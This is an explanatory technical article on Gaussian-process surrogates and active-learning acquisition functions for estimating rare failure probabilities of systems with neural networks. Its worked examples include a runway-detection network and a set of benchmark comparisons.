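# Gaussian-process surrogates and active learning for finding rare failures in AI systems

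## What are Gaussian-process surrogates, and why use them to test AI systems?

A Gaussian-process surrogate is a statistical model that stands in for a slow or expensive experiment. An engineer runs the experiment a few dozen or a few hundred times, fits the model to the results, and uses it to predict the results at untried settings. Each prediction comes with an error bar, which helps the engineer decide which setting to test next. Choosing each run using a model fitted to the earlier ones is called active learning. Reliability engineers developed the combination of surrogates and active learning to estimate how often a bridge or an aircraft part would fail. Researchers have since applied it to systems that contain neural networks, which can also fail rarely and be slow to test.

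In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network designed to find the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. The network marks the runway's corners and draws a box around it, and an automatic landing system can then estimate the aircraft's position from those marks. For each test, the researchers chose a glide slope angle (how steeply the aircraft descends, from 1 to 7 degrees) and a distance to the runway (from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and the flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera's view from that position. The network then either detected the runway or missed it.

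One *test* is one run of that whole chain at a chosen input $x$, here an angle and a distance. The test returns a *score* $g(x)$, and the system fails when $g(x) \le 0$. Engineers call $g$ the limit-state function or performance function. The runway detector's result is only a detection or a miss, which can be coded as +1 or −1, but most of the theory assumes a score that shrinks gradually as the system gets closer to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) lists miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest, as a common choice. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) scored a self-driving car by its smallest time to collision during a simulated drive. Subtracting the smallest acceptable value from either measure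 gives a $g$ that reaches zero where failure begins.

A rule with several conditions can also be written as a single score. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. At each moment, we can compute the larger of (horizontal gap − 500) and (vertical gap − 100). The score is the lowest value this quantity reaches during the flight, and it is negative exactly when the aircraft break the rule. Such scores can have kinks, and the variable with the larger numbers can dominate them, so the choice of score affects how easy $g$ is to model.

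A *failure region* is a connected set of inputs on which the system fails, and a system may have several. The *failure boundary* is the surface that separates failing inputs from safe ones. Some failures matter more than others, because aircraft rarely descend at 7 degrees. The *operating distribution*, with density $f(x)$, describes which inputs the system will meet in use. Moss and colleagues used a bell curve for the angle, centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and gave more weight to short distances, where the landing system most needs a detection. The *failure probability* is the chance that an input drawn from the operating distribution fails:

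$$p = \int_{g(x) \le 0} f(x)\, dx$$

Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, define the failure of a structure by the same integral and sign convention. Because the integral includes the operating distribution $f$, a wrong $f$ gives a wrong $p$ even if the engineer knows the failure boundary perfectly.

### Three different tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals a tester may have. *Falsification* means finding any input with $g(x) \le 0$. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failing input with the highest density $f(x)$. *Failure probability estimation* means computing $p$.

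A result that meets one of these goals can be of little use for another. Suppose the detector misses the runway on a 7-degree approach. That miss is enough for falsification, but 7 degrees lies eight standard deviations from the usual 3, so it adds practically nothing to $p$. A developer looking for bugs may still want to know about it, while a certification authority will mostly care about $p$. Moss and colleagues target the failure probability because they argue that estimating it well also meets the other two goals. A good estimate requires mapping where the failures lie, and that map contains both some failure and the most likely one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a search that stops at its first failure leaves $p$ unknown.

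All three tasks usually treat the system as a black box, where the tester chooses inputs and observes outputs without reasoning about the internals. Researchers can formally prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this, so those networks have to be tested instead.

### What random testing costs

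The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $N$ inputs from the operating distribution, test them all and take the fraction that fail. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive the cost. Each test is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$, so the fraction has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error $\delta$, and solving for $N$ gives the number of tests:

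$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}, \qquad N = \frac{1-p}{p\,\delta^2}$$

For a failure probability of 0.0001 and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is 999,900, or about a million tests. At one minute per simulation, a single machine would need almost two years. For small $p$, $Np \approx 1/\delta^2$, so a 10% error requires about a hundred observed failures however rare failure is, but when failures are rarer, the tester must run more uninformative passing tests between them.

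Finding just one failure takes fewer tests. At $p = 0.0001$, it takes 10,000 random tests on average, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of success. The runway detector is an easier case because it fails more often. Moss and colleagues estimate its failure probability at roughly 0.006, but estimating that probability with a 10% error would still take about 17,000 random tests.

O'Kelly and colleagues apply the same formula to a complete self-driving system with learned perception. Testing on real roads is even less practical. They cite an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. They instead use importance sampling, which draws simulated tests from a distribution that produces accidents more often and then reweights the results. This sped up evaluation by a factor of 2 to 20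 over random simulation, but even at a factor of 20, an evaluation that needs a million random tests would still need 50,000. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, consider simulators so slow that engineers can run them a few hundred times at most. They argue that with so few runs, even the best sampling scheme needs a surrogate.

Random testing has an advantage, which Beck and Zuev point out: its accuracy depends on neither the number of input dimensions nor the shape of the failure region, however irregular. A surrogate saves tests by assuming something about the shape of $g$. If that assumption is wrong, the savings may be worth very little.

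### From tangent planes to Gaussian processes

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested neural networks. In the 1970s they developed the first-order reliability method, which approximates the failure boundary with a flat surface. The method first transforms the inputs so that each follows an independent standard normal distribution. It then searches for the point on the boundary closest to the origin, which is the most probable failure point, and uses the tangent plane there as the flat surface. If the boundary is flat, the failure probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the distance from the origin to that point and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A $\beta$ of 3.7 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.0001. The second-order method uses a quadratic surface at the same point to allow for curvature.

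Both need few tests, but Wang and colleagues and Moustapha and colleagues warn that they can go wrong when $g$ is strongly nonlinear or when the system has several failure regions. A tangent plane at one point gives no information about a second failure region elsewhere. The runway detector had several separate failure regions.

Engineers began fitting polynomials to test results around 1990. According to Moustapha and colleagues, Faravelli used a second-order polynomial in 1989, and a year later Bucher and Bourgund fitted one quadratic to locate the most probable failure point and another to refine the boundary near it. Engineers applied Gaussian processes to this problem later, although the technique is older. Krige introduced it in geostatistics and Matheron formalised it, according to *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment*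 (2020), and many engineers still call it kriging. Efficient global reliability analysis, by Bichon and colleagues in 2008, and active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, by Echard and colleagues in 2011, established the technique in reliability work. Moustapha and colleagues find that most methods published since then modify some part of these two algorithms, and they attribute the popularity of Gaussian processes to their built-in measure of error.

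The engineer runs a few tens of tests spread over the input space, fits the surrogate, and estimates $p$ from its predictions. If the estimate has not settled, an acquisition function (a formula that ranks candidate inputs) picks the next test, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues explain that this saves tests because $p$ depends only on the sign of $g$. A surrogate can therefore be quite inaccurate far from the failure boundary without harming the estimate, so the tests can go where the sign is in doubt.

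### How a Gaussian process works

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines it in the chapter *Regression* by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected score at each input, and the kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs. These two functions completely specify the process, and together they form the *prior*, which describes the model before any test. Many users set the mean to zero, but in failure testing this is a strong assumption because it gives every untested input a 50% chance of failing.

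The kernel encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar scores. The most common kernels depend only on the distance $r$ between two inputs and have two parameters. The variance $s^2$ sets how widely scores vary overall, and the *length-scale* $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be while their scores stay strongly correlated.

| Kernel | $k(r)$ | Smoothness of the functions | Correlation at $r = 0.1\ell$, $\ell$, $2\ell$ |
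|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | $s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$ | Derivatives of every order | 0.995, 0.61, 0.14 |
| Matérn 5/2 | $s^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{5}r}{\ell}\right)$ | Two derivatives | 0.992, 0.52, 0.14 |
| Matérn 3/2 | $s^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}r}{\ell}\right)$ | One derivative | 0.987, 0.48, 0.14 |
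| Matérn 1/2 | $s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r}{\ell}\right)$ | Continuous, no derivative | 0.905, 0.37, 0.14 |

The four kernels give nearly the same correlation between scores two length-scales apart. At shorter distances, the squared-exponential kernel correlates scores very strongly, while Matérn 1/2 lets them differ more. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's argument that the squared-exponential kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and that the Matérn family is the better default. Moss and colleagues chose Matérn 1/2 for the runway detector because it captures more variation between neighbouring scores.

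The length-scale also determines how many failure boundaries to expect before any data are observed. For a one-dimensional Gaussian process with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel, Rasmussen and Williams give the expected number of times the function rises through zero as $1/(2\pi\ell)$ per unit of input. The function must fall through zero about as often, so the expected total is $1/(\pi\ell)$ crossings, each of which is a failure boundary. With a length-scale of 1 degree, the 6-degree range of glide slopes should contain about two. When inputs have different units, such as degrees and nautical miles, each can have its own length-scale, and $r^2/\ell^2$ becomes $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)^2/\ell_j^2$.

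All the kernels in the table are *stationary*, meaning they depend only on the difference $x - x'$ and not on where the two inputs lie. Under a stationary kernel, the scores of two approaches half a degree apart are equally correlated whether the aircraft is 4 miles out or about to touch down. This assumption is a problem where failure begins abruptly.

Now suppose the engineer has run tests at $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and observed the scores $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. One can picture the next step as drawing endless functions from the prior and throwing away all that disagree with the observed scores. The functions that survive form the *posterior*. Because everything is normal, two formulas do the job exactly. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ for the vector of covariances between a new input $x$ and the tested ones, and $\mathbf{m}$ for the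 prior means at the tested inputs. The posterior mean and variance at $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

If repeated tests at one input give different scores, we add the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$. The posterior mean $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the posterior variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is the prior variance minus the reduction from the tests. The model's probability that $x$ fails is $\Phi(-\mu(x)/\sigma(x))$.

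For example, suppose the model has a zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel with $s^2 = 1$, and the only test so far returned a score of 2, well above the failure threshold. One length-scale away, the predicted score is 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80, which gives a 6% chance of failure. Three length-scales away, the predicted score is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.00, and the chance of failure is 49%, because the test provides almost no information about inputs that far away. If the test had returned 0.2 instead of 2, the chance of failure at one length-scale would have been 44%, with the same standard deviation of 0.80.

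That last point holds in general, because the scores $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the formula for $\sigma^2(x)$. Once the kernel parameters are fixed, the posterior variance depends on which inputs were tested and not on the results, as *Regression* notes. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) cites a result by Novak and Woźniakowski that helps explain why. The posterior variance equals the smallest worst-case squared error that any prediction rule could achieve from tests at those inputs, where the worst case is taken over a class of functions defined by the kernel. Because it covers the whole class, the worst case cannot depend on which of those functions the engineer is testing. In practice, a failure surrounded by passing tests will move the predicted mean without widening the error bars around it.

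The scores can still influence the variance indirectly, because users often estimate the kernel parameters from them. The usual method picks the parameters that maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log-probability of the observed scores under the prior. With a zero mean this is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

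The first term favours kernels that fit the scores, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit nearly anything. The estimate matters a good deal. *Regression* shows one set of points, generated with a length-scale of 1, fitted with two wrong length-scales. At 0.3, the error bars grow rapidly just beyond each data point, so a tester would waste tests. At 3, the model treats real variation as noise, so a tester could miss a narrow failure region.

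Computation is rarely an obstacle at this scale. Fitting the surrogate to $n$ tests takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is trivial for hundreds of tests but slow for tens of thousands. After fitting, a prediction takes very little computation compared with a simulation, so the engineer can evaluate the surrogate at a million inputs drawn from the operating distribution, which would take too long on the real system.

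### What counts as an input?

Everything above assumes that an input is a short list of numbers and that nearby lists tend to produce similar outputs. A finite-element model of a bridge already fits these assumptions because its inputs are loads and material strengths. For an AI system, the tester has to choose how to describe inputs numerically, and there are broadly three options.

The network itself receives raw data, such as pixels for a vision system or tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for text. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers. Nearly all such lists are visual static that no camera will ever produce, so it is hard to write down an operating distribution. Shifting a runway a few pixels sideways can also change the list more than erasing the runway. Tokens are worse in one respect, since token 500 is not "between" 499 and 501 in any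 useful sense. Rasmussen and Williams describe kernels for strings and trees, so using text is mathematically possible. The difficulty is finding a kernel under which similar inputs have similar scores.

Scenario parameters are a few physical quantities from which a simulator builds the full input. Moss and colleagues deliberately searched over angle and distance rather than pixels, which X-Plane rendered. This way of describing inputs is the one that resembles an engineering simulator's. The parameters are continuous, a small change in angle gives a slightly different view of the same runway, and flight records can supply the operating distribution. The network is just one more component between the input parameters and the output score.

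The resemblance weakens as the list of parameters grows. O'Kelly and colleagues also describe traffic by parameters, but theirs include the learned behaviour of the surrounding drivers as well as every vehicle's starting position and speed, and they call the resulting search space high-dimensional. Moustapha and colleagues left problems with hundreds of dimensions out of their benchmark of reliability methods because such problems need special treatment. A short list, however, can omit the conditions that cause failures. If a detector fails only on wet tarmac at dusk, a search over angle and distance will not find those failures, and the estimated $p$ will not include them. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and other airports, but each addition makes the surrogate harder to fit.

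An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a raw input, usually so that inputs with similar content are close together. Embeddings give text and images the continuous coordinates and meaningful distances that a kernel needs, without requiring a simulator. But they commonly have hundreds of dimensions or more, and inputs with similar content can still have different scores. When the acquisition function picks a point in the embedding space, the tester also needs an actual sentence or picture that maps to it, and there may not be one. Scenario parameters avoid this problem.

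## How does the method choose the next test?

The surrogate gives every input a predicted score and an error bar, and the acquisition function turns those two numbers into a choice of test. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, set out active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, the loop that most engineers now start from. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, restate the loop in seven steps:

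1. Run a small initial set of tests.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. Draw a large pool of inputs from the operating distribution and compute the predicted score $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each.
4. Estimate the failure probability as the fraction of the pool with $\mu(x) \le 0$.
5. Stop if the estimate is precise enough.
6. Otherwise, evaluate the acquisition function at every input in the pool and pick the best one.
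7. Run the real test there, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

The initial tests should cover the input space evenly, and engineers usually place them with Latin hypercube sampling. To place 12 tests of the runway detector this way, we would divide the range of glide slopes and the range of distances into 12 equal slices each, then arrange the tests so that every slice contains exactly one. *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) calls the number of initial tests a largely open question and passes on a rule of thumb of ten tests per input dimension.

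The pool is much larger than the set of initial tests. In their worked example, Schöbi and Sudret used a pool of a million inputs and 12 initial tests. The pool is used both to estimate $p$ and to supply candidates for the next test, and it can be too small for either purpose. Moustapha and colleagues warn that when $p$ is below one in a million, the pool may contain no failing inputs. They recommend drawing candidates with a sampling algorithm designed to move towards rare inputs.

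Efficient global reliability analysis (EGRA), the earlier method by Bichon and colleagues, searches the continuous input space for the best next test, which is a harder optimisation problem than ranking a finite pool. It estimates $p$ only after the last test.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

AK-MCS picks the candidate with the smallest value of

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)}$$

$U$ is the number of standard deviations between the predicted score and the failure threshold. The surrogate labels an input "safe" if $\mu(x) > 0$ and "failing" otherwise, and the probability under the surrogate that this label is wrong is $\Phi(-U)$. An input with $U = 2$ has a 2.3% chance of being mislabeled, and one with $U = 0$ has a 50% chance. Choosing the smallest $U$ therefore means testing the input that the surrogate is most likely to have mislabeled.

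Another way to measure the same doubt is the entropy of the pass/fail prediction. If $q = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ is the predicted probability of failure, the entropy in bits is

$$H(x) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

It equals 1 when the outcome is a coin toss and 0 when the surrogate is certain.

Consider a pool with three candidates:

| Candidate | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $U$ | $\Phi(-U)$ | Entropy (bits) | Variance $\sigma^2$ |
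|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.63 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

$U$, the misclassification probability and the entropy all select A. A rule that tests wherever the variance is largest would select B, whose score is very uncertain but probably positive. C has the predicted score closest to zero, but its error bar is so small that the surrogate gives it a 97.7% probability of passing, so testing it would add little information.

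$U$ and entropy always rank the candidates in a pool identically because both depend only on how far $q$ is from one half. The variance of the pass/fail outcome, $q(1-q)$, gives the same ranking. Switching between these formulas therefore doesn't change which test is chosen, as long as the rule scores each candidate separately.

EGRA's acquisition function, the *expected feasibility function* (EFF), does behave differently. It rewards a candidate for probably having a score within a band around zero, and gives more credit the closer the score is to zero:

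$$\mathrm{EFF}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\varepsilon(x) - |g(x)|,\, 0\right)\right], \qquad \varepsilon(x) = 2\sigma(x)$$

The expectation is over the surrogate's distribution for $g(x)$, and it has a closed form in terms of $\Phi$ and the normal density. For our three candidates, EFF is 0.23, 0.92 and 0.004, so the method tests B next. Because the band widens in proportion to $\sigma$, EFF equals $\sigma$ multiplied by a quantity that depends only on $U$. That quantity is slightly higher for A than for B (1.14 against 0.92), but B's error bar is five times as wide. Using EFF therefore often leads to testing a poorly known input even when using $U$ would select one closer to the predicted boundary.

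### Looking ahead to the result

A test also gives information about neighbouring inputs, but none of the rules above accounts for this. Suppose the pool contains A, C and ten near-copies of B whose scores are almost perfectly correlated with each other, while A and C are correlated with nothing else. Adding up the misclassification probabilities gives 1.92 expected errors across these twelve inputs. $U$ still chooses A, although testing A would settle only A and leave 1.61 expected errors, while testing any one of the copies of B would settle all ten and leave 0.33.

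*Stepwise uncertainty reduction* (SUR), which Bect and colleagues developed for this problem, ranks candidates by the expected error after the test. Ideally it would minimise the expected squared error of the failure probability itself. Bect and colleagues found no closed form or efficient approximation for that quantity, so they derived upper bounds that are easier to compute. One of the resulting criteria is

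$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int \Phi(-U_{\text{new}}(y))\, f(y)\, dy \;\Big|\; \text{test at } x\right]$$

Here $U_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the value of $U$ at input $y$ after the surrogate is updated with the test at $x$, and $f$ is the density of the operating distribution. The integral is the surrogate's estimate of the share of future inputs it will mislabel, and the rule picks the $x$ that minimizes this estimate.

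We don't know the result of the test in advance, but the surrogate predicts that it will be normal with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Write $c(x,y)$ for the posterior covariance between the scores at $x$ and $y$. If a noiseless test returned $z$, the prediction at $y$ would become

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(y) = \mu(y) + \frac{c(x,y)}{\sigma^2(x)}\,(z - \mu(x)), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}(y) = \sigma^2(y) - \frac{c(x,y)^2}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

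The new variance doesn't depend on $z$, so only the means need recomputing for each possible result. Bect and colleagues found that 12 representative, weighted values of $z$ were enough. For each value, they averaged the misclassification probability over the pool.

The calculation is slow because it compares every candidate with every other input. With a million of each and 12 results, choosing one test takes 12 trillion updates. Bect and colleagues reduce the work by keeping only the inputs with the highest misclassification probability, reasoning that the rest are probably far from the boundary and contribute little error. In their experiments, keeping as few as 200 made almost no difference to performance, and it reduces the number of updates to 480,000.

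SUR looks only one step ahead and picks each test as though it were the last. An optimal plan would account for how each result changes all later choices, but Bect and colleagues explain that computing one becomes infeasible beyond a few steps. Other rules also have look-ahead versions, and *Bayesian sequential design of computer experiments for quantile set inversion* (2022) cites one for Bichon's criterion.

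### Why tests bunch together

Some clustering is desirable. In Schöbi and Sudret's two-dimensional example, the added tests clustered around the failure boundary, where the sign of $g$ is uncertain. Clustering becomes a problem when the tests are concentrated on one stretch of the boundary and the rest is left largely untested.

This can happen because $U$ is zero everywhere on the predicted boundary, however precisely the surrogate locates each part. Suppose the runway detector had a continuous score and the surrogate predicted two boundaries, one at a shallow glide slope and one at a steep one. The predicted score changes by 1 per degree at both, but its standard deviation is 0.01 near the shallow boundary and 1 near the steep one. The surrogate therefore locates the shallow boundary to within about a hundredth of a degree and the steep one to within about a degree. An input exactly on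 either predicted boundary has $U = 0$ and an entropy of 1 bit. The rule ranks the two boundaries equally, so its choice depends on which pool member happens to lie closest to a predicted crossing.

After a test near the shallow boundary, refitting the surrogate shifts its predicted crossing slightly. This creates a new point with $U = 0$ very close to the last test, and the rule may well select it next. The method can use many tests this way to refine one boundary by tiny amounts, and it may never test a failure region that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe.

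Bunching tests together can also worsen the fit. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning* (Moran and Morato, 2026) describes this in a problem with 40 inputs. When a rule concentrated its tests near the boundary, the fitting procedure shortened the length-scales to match the densely tested area. The surrogate then generalised worse to sparsely tested areas, and for some rules the error in $p$ fell and then rose again.

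### Ways to spread the tests

**Weighting by density** multiplies $\Phi(-U)$ by $f(x)$ to favour doubtful inputs that the system will often meet. Moustapha and colleagues trace it to Dubourg and colleagues in 2012 and to the *least improvement function* of Sun and colleagues in 2017. Suppose candidate A is a 4-degree approach and B a 3-degree approach. Under the runway study's bell curve, 4 degrees has only 0.135 times the density of 3 degrees, so A's weighted score falls to 0.042 and the method picks B, which scores 0.159. This makes sense for estimating $p$, but less so for a developer who wants to find bugs wherever they are. It also doesn't stop tests from bunching within a stretch of boundary where the density is high.

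**Integrate the error.** SUR deals with bunching more directly, because it measures how much of the input space a test would settle. If the predicted score crosses zero in a straight line with slope $b$, and $\sigma$ is roughly constant nearby, the expected width of the mislabelled strip is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\left(-\frac{b|h|}{\sigma}\right) dh = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\sigma}{b} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\sigma}{b}$$

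where $h$ is the distance from the predicted crossing. The strip is 0.008 degrees wide at the shallow boundary and 0.8 degrees wide at the steep one. If both glide slopes are equally common, settling the steep boundary removes a hundred times as much error.

Moran and Morato make the trade-off explicit by treating the choice as a problem with two objectives, small $|\mu|$ and large $\sigma$. Testing where $|\mu|$ is small refines the known boundary (exploitation), and testing where $\sigma$ is large investigates poorly known areas (exploration). They discard a candidate if another is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto front*, which is often less than 0.2% of a pool of a million. They prove that any rule that always favors smaller $|\mu|$ and larger $\sigma$, including $U$ and EFF, selects from this front.

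All three of our candidates are on the front, since C has the smallest $|\mu|$, B has the largest $\sigma$, and A is between them on both. To pick one, Moran and Morato rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and measure each candidate's distance from an ideal point that is best on both, with a weight $\gamma$ on exploration. For our pool, this chooses B when $\gamma$ is above about 0.60, C when it is below about 0.02, and A otherwise. If the two objectives were instead the pass/fail entropy and the variance, A would beat C on both, leaving a choice between A and B.

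The weight can change during the search. Moran and Morato's scheduled rule lowers $\gamma$ from 1 to 0 over the first 50 added tests. Their adaptive rule keeps $\gamma$ high while the estimate of $p$ is still changing and lowers it as the estimate settles. A search can also combine different rules, as the runway study did with three.

**Choose tests in batches.** A tester with ten simulators wants ten inputs at once. The ten smallest values of $U$ may belong to ten near-copies of the same input, so this is where bunching wastes the most. Moustapha and colleagues suggest grouping the candidates into clusters and using the clusters to pick several tests. Wang and colleagues instead choose the whole batch $D$ together, by the information its results $\mathbf{y}$ should give about the boundary's location $\mathbf{z}$:

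$$I(D) = \mathbb{H}[\mathbf{y} \mid D] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln |C(\mathbf{z}, D)|\right] + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the entropy of the batch's results, which is high when they are hard to predict. The second term subtracts the entropy that would remain if we knew a point $\mathbf{z}$ on the boundary, where $C$ is the covariance of the results given that point. Two tests close together would return nearly the same score, so the second test would add little information, and the criterion therefore spreads the batch out. Wang and colleagues argue that the criterion also suits testers who want to know which events cause failure, because it targets the boundary and not $p$.

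### The 2021 benchmark

Moustapha and colleagues surveyed this literature and compared 39 strategies on 20 problems. Each strategy combined a surrogate, an algorithm for estimating $p$ from it, an acquisition function and a stopping rule. The problems had between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3 in 100 down to about 1 in 10 million. Eighteen were mathematical formulas, and the other two used a finite-element model of a transmission tower. The researchers repeated nearly every analysis 15 times with different initial tests, for a total of more than 12,000 runs, including those of two baselines without surrogates.

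They compared three kinds of surrogate. The first was an ordinary Gaussian process with a constant mean and a squared-exponential kernel. The second was a *polynomial chaos expansion*, a weighted sum of polynomials chosen to suit the input distribution. The third, *PC-Kriging*, is a Gaussian process that uses such a sum as its mean function. For the Gaussian-process surrogates, they chose the next test using either $U$ or EFF. The polynomial surrogate has no built-in error bar, so they refitted it to resampled data and tested where the refitted versions disagreed most about pass or fail.

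No strategy was best on every problem. The best overall combination used PC-Kriging, $U$, and subset simulation, which estimates a rare probability as a product of less rare ones. $U$ generally did better than EFF, whose results worsened considerably on problems with 20 or more inputs. But the strategy that ranked highest for saving tests used EFF. In 69% of runs, it reached an acceptable answer with at most twice as many tests as the strategy that needed the fewest. The ordinary Gaussian process, the most popular surrogate in the literature, performed noticeably worse than the others on problems with 20 or more inputs.

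The recommended combination also did well in a challenge run by the Dutch research organisation TNO. Nine groups could submit inputs to a server and receive scores, but could not see the functions that produced them. Moustapha and colleagues report that their method was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of the 27 problems.

The benchmark's accuracy criterion was fairly generous, since it allowed a 5% error in the reliability index $\beta = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which at $\beta = 3.7$ roughly doubles or halves $p$. The benchmark also provides little evidence on the remedies for bunching. Moustapha and colleagues note that their acquisition functions were all very similar, and they did not test density weighting or batches. Their framework includes SUR, but the 39 strategies they tested do not.

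### Exploration and exploitation as separate goals

Moran and Morato compared 11 acquisition functions, keeping the surrogate (a Gaussian process with a Matérn 3/2 kernel) and everything else fixed. Each run began with 10 tests and continued to 200 if the function being tested had two inputs, or 500 if it had more. They repeated each run with 15 different sets of initial tests and recorded how many tests each acquisition function needed to reach a target error in $p$.

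For each function, they ranked all 165 runs by number of tests, with lower ranks for fewer tests. Two of the six main functions are versions of the *four-branch function*, in which four stretches of failure boundary surround the typical inputs and meet at sharp corners. For eight of the rules, the table gives averages calculated from the published ranks, with these two functions separate from the other four.

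| Acquisition function | Four-branch (2 versions) | Other four functions | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio (random choice among existing rules) | 46.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| Scheduled shift from exploration to exploitation | 67.9 | 60.9 | 63.2 |
| Look-ahead (expected integrated error reduction) | 70.7 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Adaptive shift | 77.6 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| EFF | 68.1 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Density-weighted rule (REIF2) | 106.0 | 71.1 | 82.7 |
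| $U$ | 126.8 | 65.4 | 85.9 |
| Fixed compromise | 92.3 | 96.9 | 95.4 |

$U$ came tenth of the 11 overall, mostly because of the four-branch function, where it missed the target in nearly all runs. Moran and Morato suggest that it tends to get trapped in certain failure regions. They worked out which weight would have led to each choice and found that $U$ favoured almost pure exploitation from the first added test to the last. EFF began with an even balance and moved towards exploitation after about 25 tests. On the other four functions, $U$ ranked fourth, well ahead of EFF, because a rule that goes straight to the boundary does well when the boundary is easy to find.

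The fixed compromise came last, so shifting the balance during the search seems to matter more than keeping it even. The density-weighted rule was erratic, with the lowest median number of tests on one of the oscillator problems but the worst result on an additional function with 40 inputs. The look-ahead rule did well on the six main functions, but a run of 200 tests took about three hours of computing, compared with 25 to 30 minutes for the simple rules. That difference is negligible if each real test takes an hour, but not if it takes a second.

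The exact ranking of the rules is somewhat uncertain, because several of the targets were stricter than the measurement allowed. For one version of the four-branch function, the target was a 0.1% error in a failure probability of 0.00446. Moran and Morato estimated $p$ from ten million random draws on the surrogate. By the formula for random testing, such an estimate has a relative error of about 0.5% even if the surrogate is perfect. Reaching the target was therefore partly luck, as it was for four of the other five main functions. But the weakness of $U$ on the four-branch function also shows in the error curves, where it often needed nearly twice as many tests as other rules to reach a comparable error.

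This also helps reconcile the study with the 2021 benchmark, where $U$ was the recommended choice. That benchmark compared $U$ directly only with EFF, used mostly problems without the four-branch structure, and set a much looser error threshold for success. $U$ is a reasonable choice for a tester who expects a single, easily found boundary, but one who suspects several separate failure regions has good reason to use some tests to explore first.

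## How is a failure probability computed from the surrogate?

AK-MCS estimates the failure probability as the fraction of its pool of $M$ inputs that the surrogate predicts to fail:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\mu(x_i) \le 0]$$

This is the *plug-in estimate*, because the predicted score takes the place of the real one. Its error has three sources. The random pool may contain more or fewer failing inputs than its fair share, which is sampling error. Some inputs are *false-safe*, meaning that they fail although the surrogate predicts they are safe, and these lower the estimate. Others are false alarms, which raise it. If $F$ of the $M$ inputs really fail, then

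$$\hat p - p = \left(\frac{F}{M} - p\right) + \frac{\text{false alarms}}{M} - \frac{\text{false-safe inputs}}{M}$$

A larger pool reduces only the sampling error. It does nothing about a misplaced failure boundary.

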